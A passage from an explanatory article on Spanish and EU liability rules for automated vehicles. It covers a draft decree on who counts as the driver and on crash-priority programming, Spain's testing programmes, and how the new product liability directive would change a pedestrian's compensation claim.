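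This seems to answer the old question of who drives an empty car, but only for traffic law. A judge applying the motor liability law might treat the holder as the driver, but the draft does not require it. Núñez Zorrilla regards this as the main gap. She thinks the existing law works up to level 3 of automation, where a human still counts as the driver even if the system is steering. At levels 4 and 5 there is no human driver, and she proposes new provisions in the motor liability law itself.

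Her argument about level 3 is open to doubt because she describes the user as constantly watching the road. On the usual definition, the user may look away until the car prompts them to take over. They can still be the driver in a claim for injuries, but a claim for damaged property requires negligence, which is hard to show when the rules allow the user to look away.

The draft also covers how a car is programmed to choose between crashes. Automated systems would have to put road safety and human life first, then prevent or reduce damage to property, and then keep traffic moving. So a car should hit a parked van rather than a child. But the draft gives no rule for choosing between the car's occupant and the children in the school bus, which leaves the manufacturer to make that decision and face any claim that follows from it.

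The decree may never take effect. The government's *Plan Anual Normativo 2026* (2026) lists three road safety decrees, on vehicle recalls, intelligent transport systems and vulnerable road users, but none on automated driving. The plan also includes a bill on AI governance, which concerns supervision and penalties rather than compensation.

Spain has moved faster on testing. In July 2025 the traffic authority launched ES-AV, a framework programme for testing automated vehicles on public roads in phases. *Ley 9/2025, de 3 de diciembre, de Movilidad Sostenible* (2025) also provides for controlled test spaces for new forms of transport. These spaces resemble the test zones in Sánchez del Campo's book, though nothing suggests that the book influenced them. Neither the programme nor the law gives an injured bystander a general right to compensation without proof of fault.

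### What changes for the pedestrian

If somebody was in the driver's seat, the woman hit on the zebra crossing still has her easy claim against the motor insurer for her 90,000 euros of injuries. Her claim against the manufacturer changes if the car reached the market after 9 December 2026 and Spain has transposed the directive. She can then argue that driving over a clearly marked crossing was an obvious malfunction, and the court will presume a defect unless the manufacturer disproves it. She can also sue the company that wrote the software. She can recover the cost of restoring her family photographs and all 900 euros for the laptop, instead of the 400 she could recover under the old rules.

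The directive also lets people who have taken over a victim's rights bring her claim, so her insurer might use it even if she never needs to. If Spanish courts accept that a motor insurer takes over a victim's rights by paying her, the insurer could use the same presumptions to recover the 90,000 euros from the manufacturer. More of the cost of bad software would then fall on the company that can correct it.

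The change matters far more to her if the car was empty, because the claim against the manufacturer may then be the only good one she has. If the draft decree came into force, she could also bring a fault claim against the holder of the system for failing to ensure that the car obeyed the traffic rules. The decree would not settle whether compulsory insurance applied.

If the manufacturer sold the car in 2025 and sent it the faulty software in 2027, it is less certain that the new rules would apply. Under the directive's preamble, a product counts as newly placed on the market when an update substantially modifies it. A new self-driving system would probably qualify, but a routine correction to the way the car recognises crossings might not. In that case the old rules would apply, and she would have to prove the defect and bear the first 500 euros of the loss on her laptop.
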